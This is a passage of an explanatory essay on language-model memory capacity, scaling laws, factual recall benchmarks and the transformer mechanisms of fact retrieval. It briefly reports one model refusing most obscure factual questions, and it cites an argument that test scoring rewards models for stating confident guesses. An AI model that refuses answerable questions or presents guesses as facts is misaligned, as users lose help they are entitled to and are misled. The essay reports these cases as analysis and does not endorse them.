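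That claim leaves out the embedding table, the part of a network that stores a row of numbers for each token. Every person, place or thing in this experiment had its own token, so the table grew with the number of facts. For the largest dataset, of 49,920 facts, the table had about 316,000 parameters and the rest of the network had 4,617. The facts amount to 700,000 bits, or about 150 bits for each parameter outside the table. That is far more than a 32-bit number can hold, so most of the information must be in the table. Counting the table's parameters as well gives 2.2 bits per parameter.

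A second experiment supports this reading. Basareh and colleagues kept the number of facts at 9,216 but used fewer and fewer different tokens, which shrank the table. The rest of the network had to grow, from 6 numbers per token to about 45. The two extremes work out at 2.2 and 1.8 bits per parameter, so information that no longer fitted in the table seems to have moved to the rest of the network, where it needed about as many parameters.

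Other set-ups give different results. Song and Ye adapted Morris and colleagues' method to networks that had to learn one random answer for each input, and measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a finished model. The best result on a model with 1.5 billion parameters was 2.00 bits per adapter parameter, and longer training might have raised it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for language models. That range is reasonable for well-trained networks, but Allen-Zhu and Li go too far in calling 2 bits a universal law.

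### Why a 16-bit parameter holds so few bits

Adding digits to each parameter increases capacity only slightly. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters of trained networks and found that rounding to 8 bits lost almost nothing, while rounding to 4 bits cut capacity from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. The stored facts must therefore depend mainly on the leading digits of each parameter.

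Each parameter also helps store many facts at once. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the last layer from a network near its storage capacity, the network could lose much more than that layer's proportional share of the stored facts. A change that improves one answer can therefore make others worse, so training has to find parameter values that work for all of them.

Older theory explains why extra precision can't solve this problem. A perceptron, a network with a single layer, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes or no. Thomas Cover in 1965 and Elizabeth Gardner in 1988 showed that a large perceptron can learn at most about two random yes-or-no answers per weight, or 2 bits per parameter. With 1,000 weights, it can learn about 2,000 answers. Beyond that, there is almost never a set of weights that gets every answer right, however many digits each weight has.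 The match with Allen-Zhu and Li's figure may be a coincidence, since language models have many layers.

John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton, studied a different kind of memory. In a Hopfield network, every simulated nerve cell is connected to every other, and each memory is a pattern of activity. If the network starts from an incomplete or garbled version of a pattern, it settles into the complete one. *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses* (Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel, 2014) reviews earlier work showing that networks of this kind store on the order of 1 bit per connection.

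That result applies to infinitely large networks. Dubreuil and colleagues studied a version whose connections could only be weak or strong, and found that it reached 20 to 40 per cent of the theoretical limit with tens of thousands of cells. Networks shown each pattern once also stored less than those shown it many times, which resembles the effect of repeated exposure in language models.

Some theorems about modern networks imply a much larger capacity. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that the number of parameters needed to memorize facts grows only with about the square root of the number of facts. At that rate, roughly 1,000 parameters could hold a million yes-or-no facts. Each parameter would then have to hold about 1,000 bits, which is possible in mathematics, where a number can have unlimited digits, but not in a 16-bit parameter.

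### Comparing a large network with a brain

A hypothetical model with 1.6 trillion parameters is somewhat larger than the chatbots Hinton described in 2023. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.2 × 10^12 bits, or 400 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits, it could hold 5.8 × 10^12 bits, or 720 gigabytes.

| Human quantity | Size in bits | The network's capacity compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional memory (Landauer) | About 10^9 | 3,200 to 5,800 times as large |
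| Intake bound over a century (Zheng and Meister) | 3.2 × 10^10 | 100 to 180 times as large |
| Storage ceiling of the synapses (Zheng and Meister) | 5 × 10^14 | 0.6 to 1.2 per cent as large |

The first row is the most favourable to the machine, but the comparison is not fair. Landauer estimated what people had actually learned and kept, while the network's figure is what it could hold after ideal training. If we compare storage ceilings instead, the network's parameters take up 2.6 × 10^13 bits at 16 bits each, only about 5 per cent of the brain's ceiling.

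The figures per parameter also come from much smaller networks. The hypothetical model is 3,200 times as large as the largest network in Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiments and 80,000 times as large as the largest that Morris and colleagues filled with random tokens. Morris and colleagues tested bigger networks only indirectly. They used their capacity figure to predict how well someone could tell whether a passage had been in a network's training text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For a network with 1.5 billion parameters, they predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 with three sizes of dataset, and measured 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For one with 125 million parameters, the middle measured score was only 0.66. These results suggest that capacity grows roughly in line with size up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the hypothetical model is a thousand times larger.

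Very large models are often mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested one that used 8.8 per cent of its parameters at a time and found that an ordinary network of the same total size could store only 1.3 times as much. Dividing by 1.3 would reduce the 400 gigabytes to about 310.

A bigger uncertainty is how much of the space holds facts. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that knowledge of English takes up 12.5 million bits. Even a hundred languages stored equally well would fill a negligible part of a network this size. But nobody knows how much capacity a chatbot uses for programming, arithmetic and style, or for scraps like the Japanese passage. Landauer's figure also leaves out skills, so comparing it with a network's whole capacity exaggerates how much more the network holds than a person does.

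A more cautious estimate is that the hypothetical model would hold roughly 8 × 10^10 bits of facts, or 10 gigabytes. This assumes a twentieth of a bit of useful knowledge per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored about that much when each useful fact appeared 100 times in training and seven-eighths of the training data was junk.

The supply of training text leads to a similar number. Allen-Zhu and Li's sample biography has 54 words, or about 72 tokens, and contains 47.6 bits, so showing it to a model 100 times takes about 7,200 tokens. Morris and colleagues mention a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If all that text were as full of facts as the biographies, it would be enough to show the model about 10^11 bits 100 times each.

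Both calculations could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Most web text probably has fewer facts per word than the biographies, which would lower the second result. But a network with plenty of spare capacity may need fewer than 100 exposures. Song and Ye's small networks needed about 37 passes over random data that filled a tenth of their capacity, and about 3,100 when the data filled half of it.

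These figures only weakly support Hinton's view that chatbots have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. At 2 bits per parameter, a network stores facts about 200,000 times as densely as a brain with Landauer's billion bits and 10^14 synapses. But even someone who took in and remembered the most that Zheng and Meister's upper bound allows would store only about one bit per 3,000 synapses. People take in too little in a lifetime to fill their synapses, however well they learn. The experimental networks, by contrast, had fewer parameters than they needed and were trained on each fact a thousand times.

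The first premise is very likely true of today's largest models if it refers to facts that people can put into words. The cautious estimates of 8 × 10^10 and 10^11 bits are 80 to 100 times Landauer's figure, and would be about ten times the corrected figure if his was too low by a factor of ten, as Merkle suggests it could be. They are also two to three times Zheng and Meister's intake bound. If the premise covers everything a brain learns, it is unproven, because nobody has measured human skills in bits. The evidence that a network can recover what it stores also comes from small networks whose training text repeated each fact in many different wordings. A chatbot's training text presents most facts with less of this repetition.

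## What larger models and more data add

A network's capacity grows roughly with its number of parameters, so the obvious way to give a model more memory is to make it larger and train it on more text. Developers plan this with scaling laws, formulas that predict how well a model will perform before they train it. The usual formulas predict how well a model guesses the next token, which is only loosely related to how many facts it can recall or how well it reasons.

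### The scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential scaling law in 2020. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used, as Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, recount. Hoffmann's team had trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and just over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that a developer who doubles a model's size should also double its training text. One of the team's methods used this formula:

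L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, averaged over all tokens. The loss for a single token is 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, if the model gives the correct token a probability of 1/2, and zero if it gives the correct token a probability of 1.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training text. The exponents a and b determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow.

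Hoffmann's team made a mistake when fitting the formula, so corrected constants are better. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the team's results from the position and colour of each dot in a published chart. Their fit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

The first row below applies these constants to Chinchilla, which Hoffmann's team built according to its own conclusions. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, or 20 tokens per parameter.

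| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss, including E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0752 | 1.9290 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0324 | 1.9311 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

Multiplying both size and text by ten lowers the loss by 0.088, or about 4 per cent. It also takes about 100 times as much computation, because the computation needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Chinchilla gives the correct token a probability of about 14 per cent on average (a geometric mean), and the largest model in the table gives it about 15 per cent. By this formula, increasing size and text without limit would not raise the figure much past 16 per cent.

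With the original constants, Chinchilla's loss from limited text was 0.142 and its loss from limited size was 0.085. Adding text therefore seemed more useful than adding parameters, and the formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team's two other methods gave about 20. Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, and the published paper rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone makes the text term about 13 per cent too large. With the corrected constants, the formula also gives about 20.

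That ratio has held up well. Hoffmann's paper left some doubt about how many parameters its models had, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) counted them in three ways and got a ratio of about 20 each time. The formula itself is less certain. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that roughly halved the prediction error, from 0.77 to 0.41, within the range of one set of training runs. The error hardly changed on the runs furthest outside that range (2.46 against 2.32), so predictions about models far larger than any that exist remain doubtful under either formula.

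Twenty tokens per parameter minimizes the training compute needed to reach a given loss. But a company that expects millions of people to use its model may prefer a smaller one trained on much more text, because a smaller model costs less to run.

### How recall grows with size

Learning a rare fact barely changes a model's average loss. A model that learns which of 300 universities an obscure person attended lowers its loss by 8.2 bits each time that fact comes up. If the fact comes up once in a billion tokens, the average loss falls by less than a hundred-millionth of a bit per token. Measuring what a model can recall therefore requires a separate test.

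Bojie Li, chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, designed a test for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. He had been asking each new model about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at his university. In May 2024, GPT-4o's answer confirmed that the contest existed but gave made-up names for its challenges. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly listed nineteen challenges from 2023. The newer model might have recalled more because it was larger, or because developers had found ways to store more facts in a network of the same size. A single question could not show which explanation was correct.

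Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Some ask when a museum, journal or university was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field, plus a paper, system, institution or co-author as evidence. Li left out questions whose answers a model could calculate or infer. He sorted the rest by which of six reference models could answer them. The third tier, for example, contains questions that a model with 32 billion parameters answered correctly and one with 7.6 billion did not. None of the six could answer the questions in the seventh tier.

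He then tested 93 open models with publicly known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score, so doubling a model's size adds about 5. Each further gain of the same size probably represents more facts than the last, because every tier has 200 questions even though there are far more obscure facts than famous ones.

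Li's test exaggerates the link between size and score because he kept questions that larger models answered and smaller ones did not. He found that the result holds without the reference models in the sample, but the questions are still biased. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that were not selected this way, provides better evidence for the link. Size explains 90 per cent of the variation in SimpleQA scores, close to the 91 per cent on Li's test, although companies had published SimpleQA results for only ten of the models.

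It is unclear whether newer models recall more than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that recall rose by 0.13 points a month after adjusting for size. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a monthly loss of 0.04 points to a gain of 0.33, so the trend is not statistically significant. It could still be real, but even a gain of 0.33 points a month would add only about 4 points a year, less than doubling a model's size would.

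Refusals complicate this because Li counts only correct answers, so a declined question scores nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51 per cent, against 73 per cent for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it declined to answer 85 per cent of the fifth-tier questions, against 15 per cent for the earlier model. A cautious model's score is therefore a lower limit on what it has stored. If open models had also become more cautious over time, that could hide a gain in knowledge. But Li's first version took marks off for wrong answers, which favours cautious models, and its trend was also flat, at −0.10 points a month, so growing caution is unlikely to be hiding a large gain.

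The first version had serious faults. Two independent researchers, Sturb and LawrenceC, reported in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. They also found that Li's program raised negative tier scores to zero, although his paper said it did not. Li replied that he and his coding agents had produced the project in about four days and that nobody had reviewed it before he posted it. The revised version fixes the scoring and removes 89 questions, but it is still a preprint by one author at a company.

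The corrections matter most for Li's attempt to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models from their test scores. His first estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC got 1.5 trillion after their corrections but warned against trusting that figure too, and Li's revised estimate ranges from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The flat trend is much more reliable. Sturb and LawrenceC tested it within companies and within model families, both with and without the scoring error, and it stayed close to zero every time.

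Li also compared two ways of measuring the size of mixture-of-experts models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. In 41 such models, the total number of parameters explained 67 per cent of the variation in scores, while the number in use explained 41 per cent. This makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts, so that a question about bridges can use different parameters from a question about poets.

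Sturb and LawrenceC think the comparison overstates the difference. Most of these models use between 10 and 40 billion parameters at a time, a range too narrow to explain much. Total parameters still did slightly better in the first version, where predictions of a model's size from its score were typically off by a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones.

A larger model can still miss facts about a famous subject. For well-known institutions and places, the models in Li's study gave the right name 73 per cent of the time but the right founding year only 47 per cent. For obscure ones, the figures were 30 and 26 per cent. Thousands of pages may name a famous bridge while only a few give the year it opened. More training text therefore improves recall mostly by repeating particular facts more often or adding missing ones.

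### How reasoning grows

If recall depends so heavily on size, a model with a tenth of the parameters should be hopelessly behind. On tests of reasoning, it often isn't. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with a quantity they call capability density:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a model from a reference series would need to reach the same test scores. Its density is that count divided by its actual number of parameters, so a 2-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Across 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Xiao and colleagues cite MiniCPM, a model with 2.4 billion parameters that matched or beat Mistral's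 7-billion-parameter model four months after the Mistral model's release.

The exact rate is very uncertain. Xiao and colleagues used six small reference models, the largest with 0.8 billion parameters, so they had to extrapolate far to judge larger ones. They also assumed that every reference model had trained on one trillion tokens, so a model trained on more text than that gets a higher density even if its developers have discovered nothing new.

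Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens reaches the same loss as one with 19 billion parameters and one trillion tokens. The smaller model's density is therefore about 2.7, entirely because of the extra text. Sturb and LawrenceC raise the same objection, asking whether the Densing Law might partly reflect developers using more computation on small models.

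Li's comparison of four other tests gives separate evidence that reasoning and recall have diverged. He used companies' published scores for open models to calculate how much newer models improved on older ones of the same size.

| Test | What it mainly asks for | Models | Gain per month, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Reasoning about advanced science | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions, with more reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
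| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual answers | 10 | 0.03 |

Models of the same size have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. Some of this improvement may come from training on the test questions, since well-known ones appear in training text. But that should raise SimpleQA scores too, and they have hardly changed. Li's explanation is that a general method for solving a kind of problem can take up less space as training improves, while a specific fact, such as the year a particular museum opened, has to be stored.

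Roberts and colleagues tested a related idea by training their own models, with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. At each of nine fixed amounts of computation, they could train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more, and they looked for the size that gave the highest probability to correct answers. The best model for questions about facts was larger, and trained on less text, than the best model for programming tasks, which they used as a stand-in for reasoning.

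The usual training mixture might have caused this, because 58 per cent of it was rich in facts and only 20 per cent was code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the code from 11 to 84 per cent and the factual text from 22 to 85 per cent. When the share of relevant text was the same, factual questions still favoured more parameters. They checked this only at the smallest amount of computation, and programming is an imperfect substitute for reasoning in general. But their result fits Li's account, and it comes from a controlled experiment rather than a comparison of models that differ in dozens of ways.

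Epoch AI, the research organization where Besiroglu and his colleagues worked, combines many tests into its Capabilities Index to measure overall ability. According to Globaïa, a website that charts the index, the scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These values are arbitrary, so only the difference between two scores is meaningful. The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Models without this feature gained 6 points a year.

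Size matters on this index. Meta released three versions of Llama 3.1 on the same day in July 2024. The version with 8 billion parameters scores 115, the one with 70 billion scores 125, and the one with 405 billion scores 129. But in April 2026, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of the largest Llama, scored 145. Li estimates that a model that much smaller should score about 17 points lower on obscure facts.

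Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow an even closer comparison. V3 scored 133 in December 2024, and the reasoning model R1 scored 140 less than a month later. Both have 671 billion parameters, so R1's extra 7 points can't come from a larger memory. On Li's test of facts, by contrast, letting models reason before answering added only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs, and nothing on the most obscure questions.

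This weakens one version of the argument that more memory leads to better decisions. If models were reasoning better mainly because they stored more information, reasoning at a fixed model size should have stayed as flat as recall. Much of the recent progress has other causes, including better training and more computation for each answer. A larger memory can still help with a decision that depends on an obscure fact, such as a rare side effect of a drug.

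### What it would take to match the synapses

Zheng and Meister's ceiling on the brain's storage is 5 × 10^14 bits. To store that much, a network would need about 140 trillion parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter, or 250 trillion at 2 bits, which is 90 to 160 times the size of the largest open model in Li's study. With 20 tokens for each parameter, training would take about 3 to 5 quadrillion tokens (3 to 5 × 10^15) and 4 to 13 million times the computation used to train Chinchilla.

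*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, after adjusting for quality and repetition. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The imaginary network would therefore need 9 to 17 times the central estimate, and about 3 to 5 times the upper end of that interval.

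Waiting for people to write more would take a long time. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, said in Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (2024) that the data on the internet was growing by about 7 per cent a year, while the data used to train AI was growing by 200 per cent. At 7 per cent a year, a stock of 300 trillion tokens would take more than 30 years to reach 3 quadrillion. Villalobos and colleagues expect that, if trends continue, developers will be using the whole existing stock some time between 2026 and 2032.

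The target is lower if we compare storage ceilings instead, since about 31 trillion parameters of 16 bits each would match the ceiling for the synapses. At 20 tokens per parameter, training would take about 600 trillion tokens, twice the central estimate of the stock of text but within the confidence interval. A network built mainly to store facts might need even less text, since Roberts and colleagues found that the best balance for answering factual questions has more parameters and fewer tokens.

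A bigger problem is that the text may not contain enough to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies hold about 0.66 bits of fact per token. If all 300 trillion tokens were as full of facts as that, and no fact appeared twice, the total would be 2 × 10^14 bits, or 40 per cent of the synaptic ceiling. Real text repeats many facts, so the total would be lower. A network could fill the remaining space only by memorizing wording. If the corrected value of E is right, even a perfect predictor would face about 2.6 bits of uncertainty per token. Memorizing all the text would then take about 8 × 10^14 bits, roughly one and a half times the synaptic ceiling, but most of that would be wording that is no use in making decisions.

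The formulas for performance give little guidance at this scale. The scaling law predicts that a network with 140 trillion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter would have a loss of 1.83, only 0.01 above the minimum. Li's straight line reaches a perfect score at about 60 trillion parameters and 106 per cent at 140 trillion, so the actual trend must level off before then.

Silicon Canals, a technology news site, lists several ways developers can continue without new public text: getting more from each token, buying access to private text, using other kinds of data and generating examples with models. Repeating the same text adds no new human observations, as the site points out, but it can still help a network retain what the text contains. The networks in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments needed hundreds of exposures to store a fact efficiently.

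Synthetic data, meaning text that models write to train other models, has a similar limit. A model can describe the same museum in fifty ways, and varied wording makes a stored fact easier to use, but it cannot supply the opening year if neither the model nor its sources have it. Synthetic data can do more for reasoning, because a program can produce endless arithmetic problems and check every answer, which lets a model practise on problems nobody has written down. One commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post doubts that companies will think it worthwhile to train models on ever more obscure facts when they could work on such exercises instead. If the commenter is right, reasoning may continue to improve while recall levels off.

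Images, sound and video could add facts nobody has put into words, such as the layout of a street or the way a patient walks. They contain much less new information than their file sizes suggest, because each frame of a video is largely predictable from the one before. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes a study that extrapolated the growth of computing power, electricity and training data to 2030 and concluded that developers could probably overcome each bottleneck. But keeping up the present rate of progress for a few years is a much smaller task than finding quadrillions of useful tokens, and may not require them.

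## How stored facts are retrieved

The second premise is that networks retrieve facts faster than people do, and reliably enough. To complete "Germany has the capital city", a network multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order rather than searching a list of facts. The result gives "Berlin" the highest probability. Researchers have a rough account of how this arithmetic produces the fact, which helps explain the speed of recall and several of its failures.

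### One question inside a transformer

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, a list of a thousand or more numbers, and every layer adds something to it. A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of many attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately.

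Feed-forward parts contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that they work like a memory made of pairs, each with a key (k) and a value (v):

output = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

Here x is the token's vector. Multiplying it by a key measures how well the two match, and f turns negative matches into zeros. Each value is a vector that makes certain next words more likely, and it is weighted in proportion to its key's match. In the paper's illustration, one key matches text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value makes "while" more likely as the next word.

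The team examined 160 keys in a small model with 4,096 key-value pairs in each of its 16 layers. For each key, a graduate student read the 25 training passages that matched it best and found at least one recurring pattern. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched particular words, such as "substitutes" at the end of a passage, while many in the upper layers matched a topic, such as television shows.

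The answer usually comes from adding up hundreds of small contributions, and rarely from a single pair. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual pair.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the point where a particular fact enters the calculation. They ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) three times on each sentence. In the first run, the model completed "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually spoiled the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" became likely again, that vector must have carried information needed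 for the answer.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector for the last token of the subject's name, about a third of the way up the network, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring what the feed-forward layers had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, then traced the rest of the route. For the question about Germany, it has three steps:

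1. At the token "Germany", the early feed-forward parts add many things associated with the country to the vector, such as the Rhine and BMW.
2. Attention copies what the sentence asks for, a capital city, to the last token.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads use this to pick "Berlin" out of Germany's vector and copy it to the last token, where the model produces the next word.

To test this, the team stopped the last token from receiving information from other tokens at particular layers. Blocking information from the words that state the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 per cent, and blocking information from the subject at higher layers lowered it by up to 60 per cent. They saw the third step in about 70 per cent of predictions. They tested only questions that the models had answered correctly, so the results give little evidence about what happens when recall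 fails.

### Corrections to the account

The third step turned out to be more complicated. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that some attention heads read only the subject and raise the probability of many words associated with Germany, including "Berlin", whatever the question is. Others read only the relation and raise the probability of many capitals, including London and Rome. The model answers "Berlin" because both groups make it more likely. The heads that read the subject also promote irrelevant words, so given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the probability of "basketball". Adding up these signals makes recall robust when they agree, but a strong wrong association could outweigh a weak correct one.

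The location of facts is also less certain than it first seemed. Meng and colleagues had changed the parameters of a single layer so that GPT-2 XL would give a new answer, such as placing the Space Needle in Paris. Such edits worked 99.8 per cent of the time on one standard test, which seemed to confirm that the layer held the facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this for 652 facts in another model, GPT-J. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well an edit worked, and the location found by tracing explained only another 0.1 per cent. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer other than the one the fact came from.

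Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the original pattern in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen models the earliest attention layers contributed more than the feed-forward parts. They report the same for a DeepSeek model, but it is built on Qwen, so it is hardly a separate case. One of their tests did not support the finding at first, because disrupting those attention layers made little difference until they used a stronger method.

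Popovič and Färber (2026) summarize the field in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*. They still treat the three steps as the standard picture, but add that several mechanisms work at once. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far smaller than the models behind the leading chatbots.

### Why a full network is no slower

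A feed-forward part with 4,096 pairs and vectors of 1,024 numbers needs about 8.4 million multiplications for each token. It needs the same number whether training has stored ten facts in it or ten thousand, so storing more facts doesn't slow retrieval. A larger network takes more computation, unless it is a mixture-of-experts model that leaves most of its parameters unused for each token.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) describes the finding that networks represent far more features than they have simulated nerve cells, so each feature must be spread over many cells that also represent other features. As more facts share the same cells, they interfere with one another, and retrieval becomes less accurate because the right answer gets a lower probability.

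People take longer to recognize a fact when they have learned other facts about the same person and place. *Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* (Anderson, 1983) describes an experiment in which participants memorized 26 sentences such as "A lawyer is in the park". Some characters and places appeared in only one sentence, and others in two or three. The participants then pressed a button to show whether they had studied a given sentence. They took 1.11 seconds on average when the character and the place each appeared in one sentence, and 1.36 seconds when each appeared in three. Errors were rare, and people usually corrected themselves at once.

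Psychologists call this the fan effect, because the links to other facts fan out from each concept. Anderson's explanation is that a concept can send out only a limited amount of activation, which is divided among its links. If someone knows three equally familiar facts about the lawyer, each link gets a third of the activation, so the right fact takes longer to reach the level needed for recognition. Learning invented facts about famous figures, such as that Napoleon was a singer, also made people slower to confirm true facts they already knew about them.

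Experts often recall facts about their own subject quickly, although on this account they should be slow. Anderson's participants took 2.16 seconds to confirm that Ted Kennedy was a senator and 2.50 seconds for Birch Bayh, whom they knew less about. Practice and connections between the facts both weaken the fan effect. *A fan effect in anaphor processing* cites research in which the effect disappeared when the facts formed a story, such as one about a doctor who went to the racetrack, studied the odds and made a selection.

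The fan effect is a small disadvantage for people, because the quarter of a second it added to recognizing unconnected facts would hardly matter in most decisions. Language models also show a version of it. In *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) found that it affected how certain the models' recall was, which they measured by token probabilities.

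### Facts a network holds but cannot produce

Allen-Zhu and Li's networks could answer almost no questions about people whose biographies they had seen in only one wording. In Part 3.1 of the same series of papers, the two researchers looked inside the networks to find out why. When the training text had varied its wording, the researchers could read a person's attributes from the vectors for the name alone. Otherwise, the attributes were tied to other words in the biography, which a short question doesn't contain.

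This is no longer much of a problem for well-known facts, because they appear on the web in thousands of wordings. Developers can also have a model rewrite rarer documents before training. But a fact that appeared on only one page, in one wording, may still be stored in the network in a way that no question can retrieve.

A related failure is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but often failed to name him as her son. Under the key-value account, this may happen because training builds keys that match "Tom Cruise" and lead to his mother's name, but building those keys does not also create keys that match her name and lead to his.

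A model can easily reverse a statement in its context window, so a current chatbot with web search can look up Mary Lee Pfeiffer and read who her son is. Without a search, the fact has to appear in both directions in the training text, which is least likely for obscure people.

Questions that need two facts are harder still. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a group of internal features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that it used Texas as a step, although it also used a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts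 they tried, so the model may handle other two-step questions differently.

In a single pass, information only moves up through the layers. If the model identifies Texas too late, the layers that could have supplied its capital have already run. Reasoning models can avoid this by writing "Dallas is in Texas", which starts a new pass with Texas in the text. That solves the problem of combining facts, but it can't supply a missing fact, and reasoning barely helped on Li's test of obscure facts.

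### Invented answers

In Anderson's model, people notice that they don't know something by waiting a set time for activation from the different words to meet, and they answer "no" if it doesn't. A network has no comparable built-in mechanism. Every pass ends with a probability for every possible next token, so the network will produce an answer unless training has made "I don't know" more likely.

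A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of asking three popular chatbots for the title of the dissertation by Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors. None gave the right title or year.

The paper argues that training would produce such errors even if the text contained no mistakes. A birthday follows no pattern, so a network that has seen it only once has little basis for predicting it. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper predicts that after this training, a model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to decline to answer, but most tests give no credit for that, while a guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point. Developers who train for high scores therefore end up rewarding guesses.

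This theory leaves out falsehoods that a model learned from its training text. *Innovation* (2026) builds on an earlier framework that counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the kind of documents the model learned from, whether or not it is true. A model that repeats a common medical myth is not hallucinating by this definition, though it could mislead a doctor as badly as a hallucination could.

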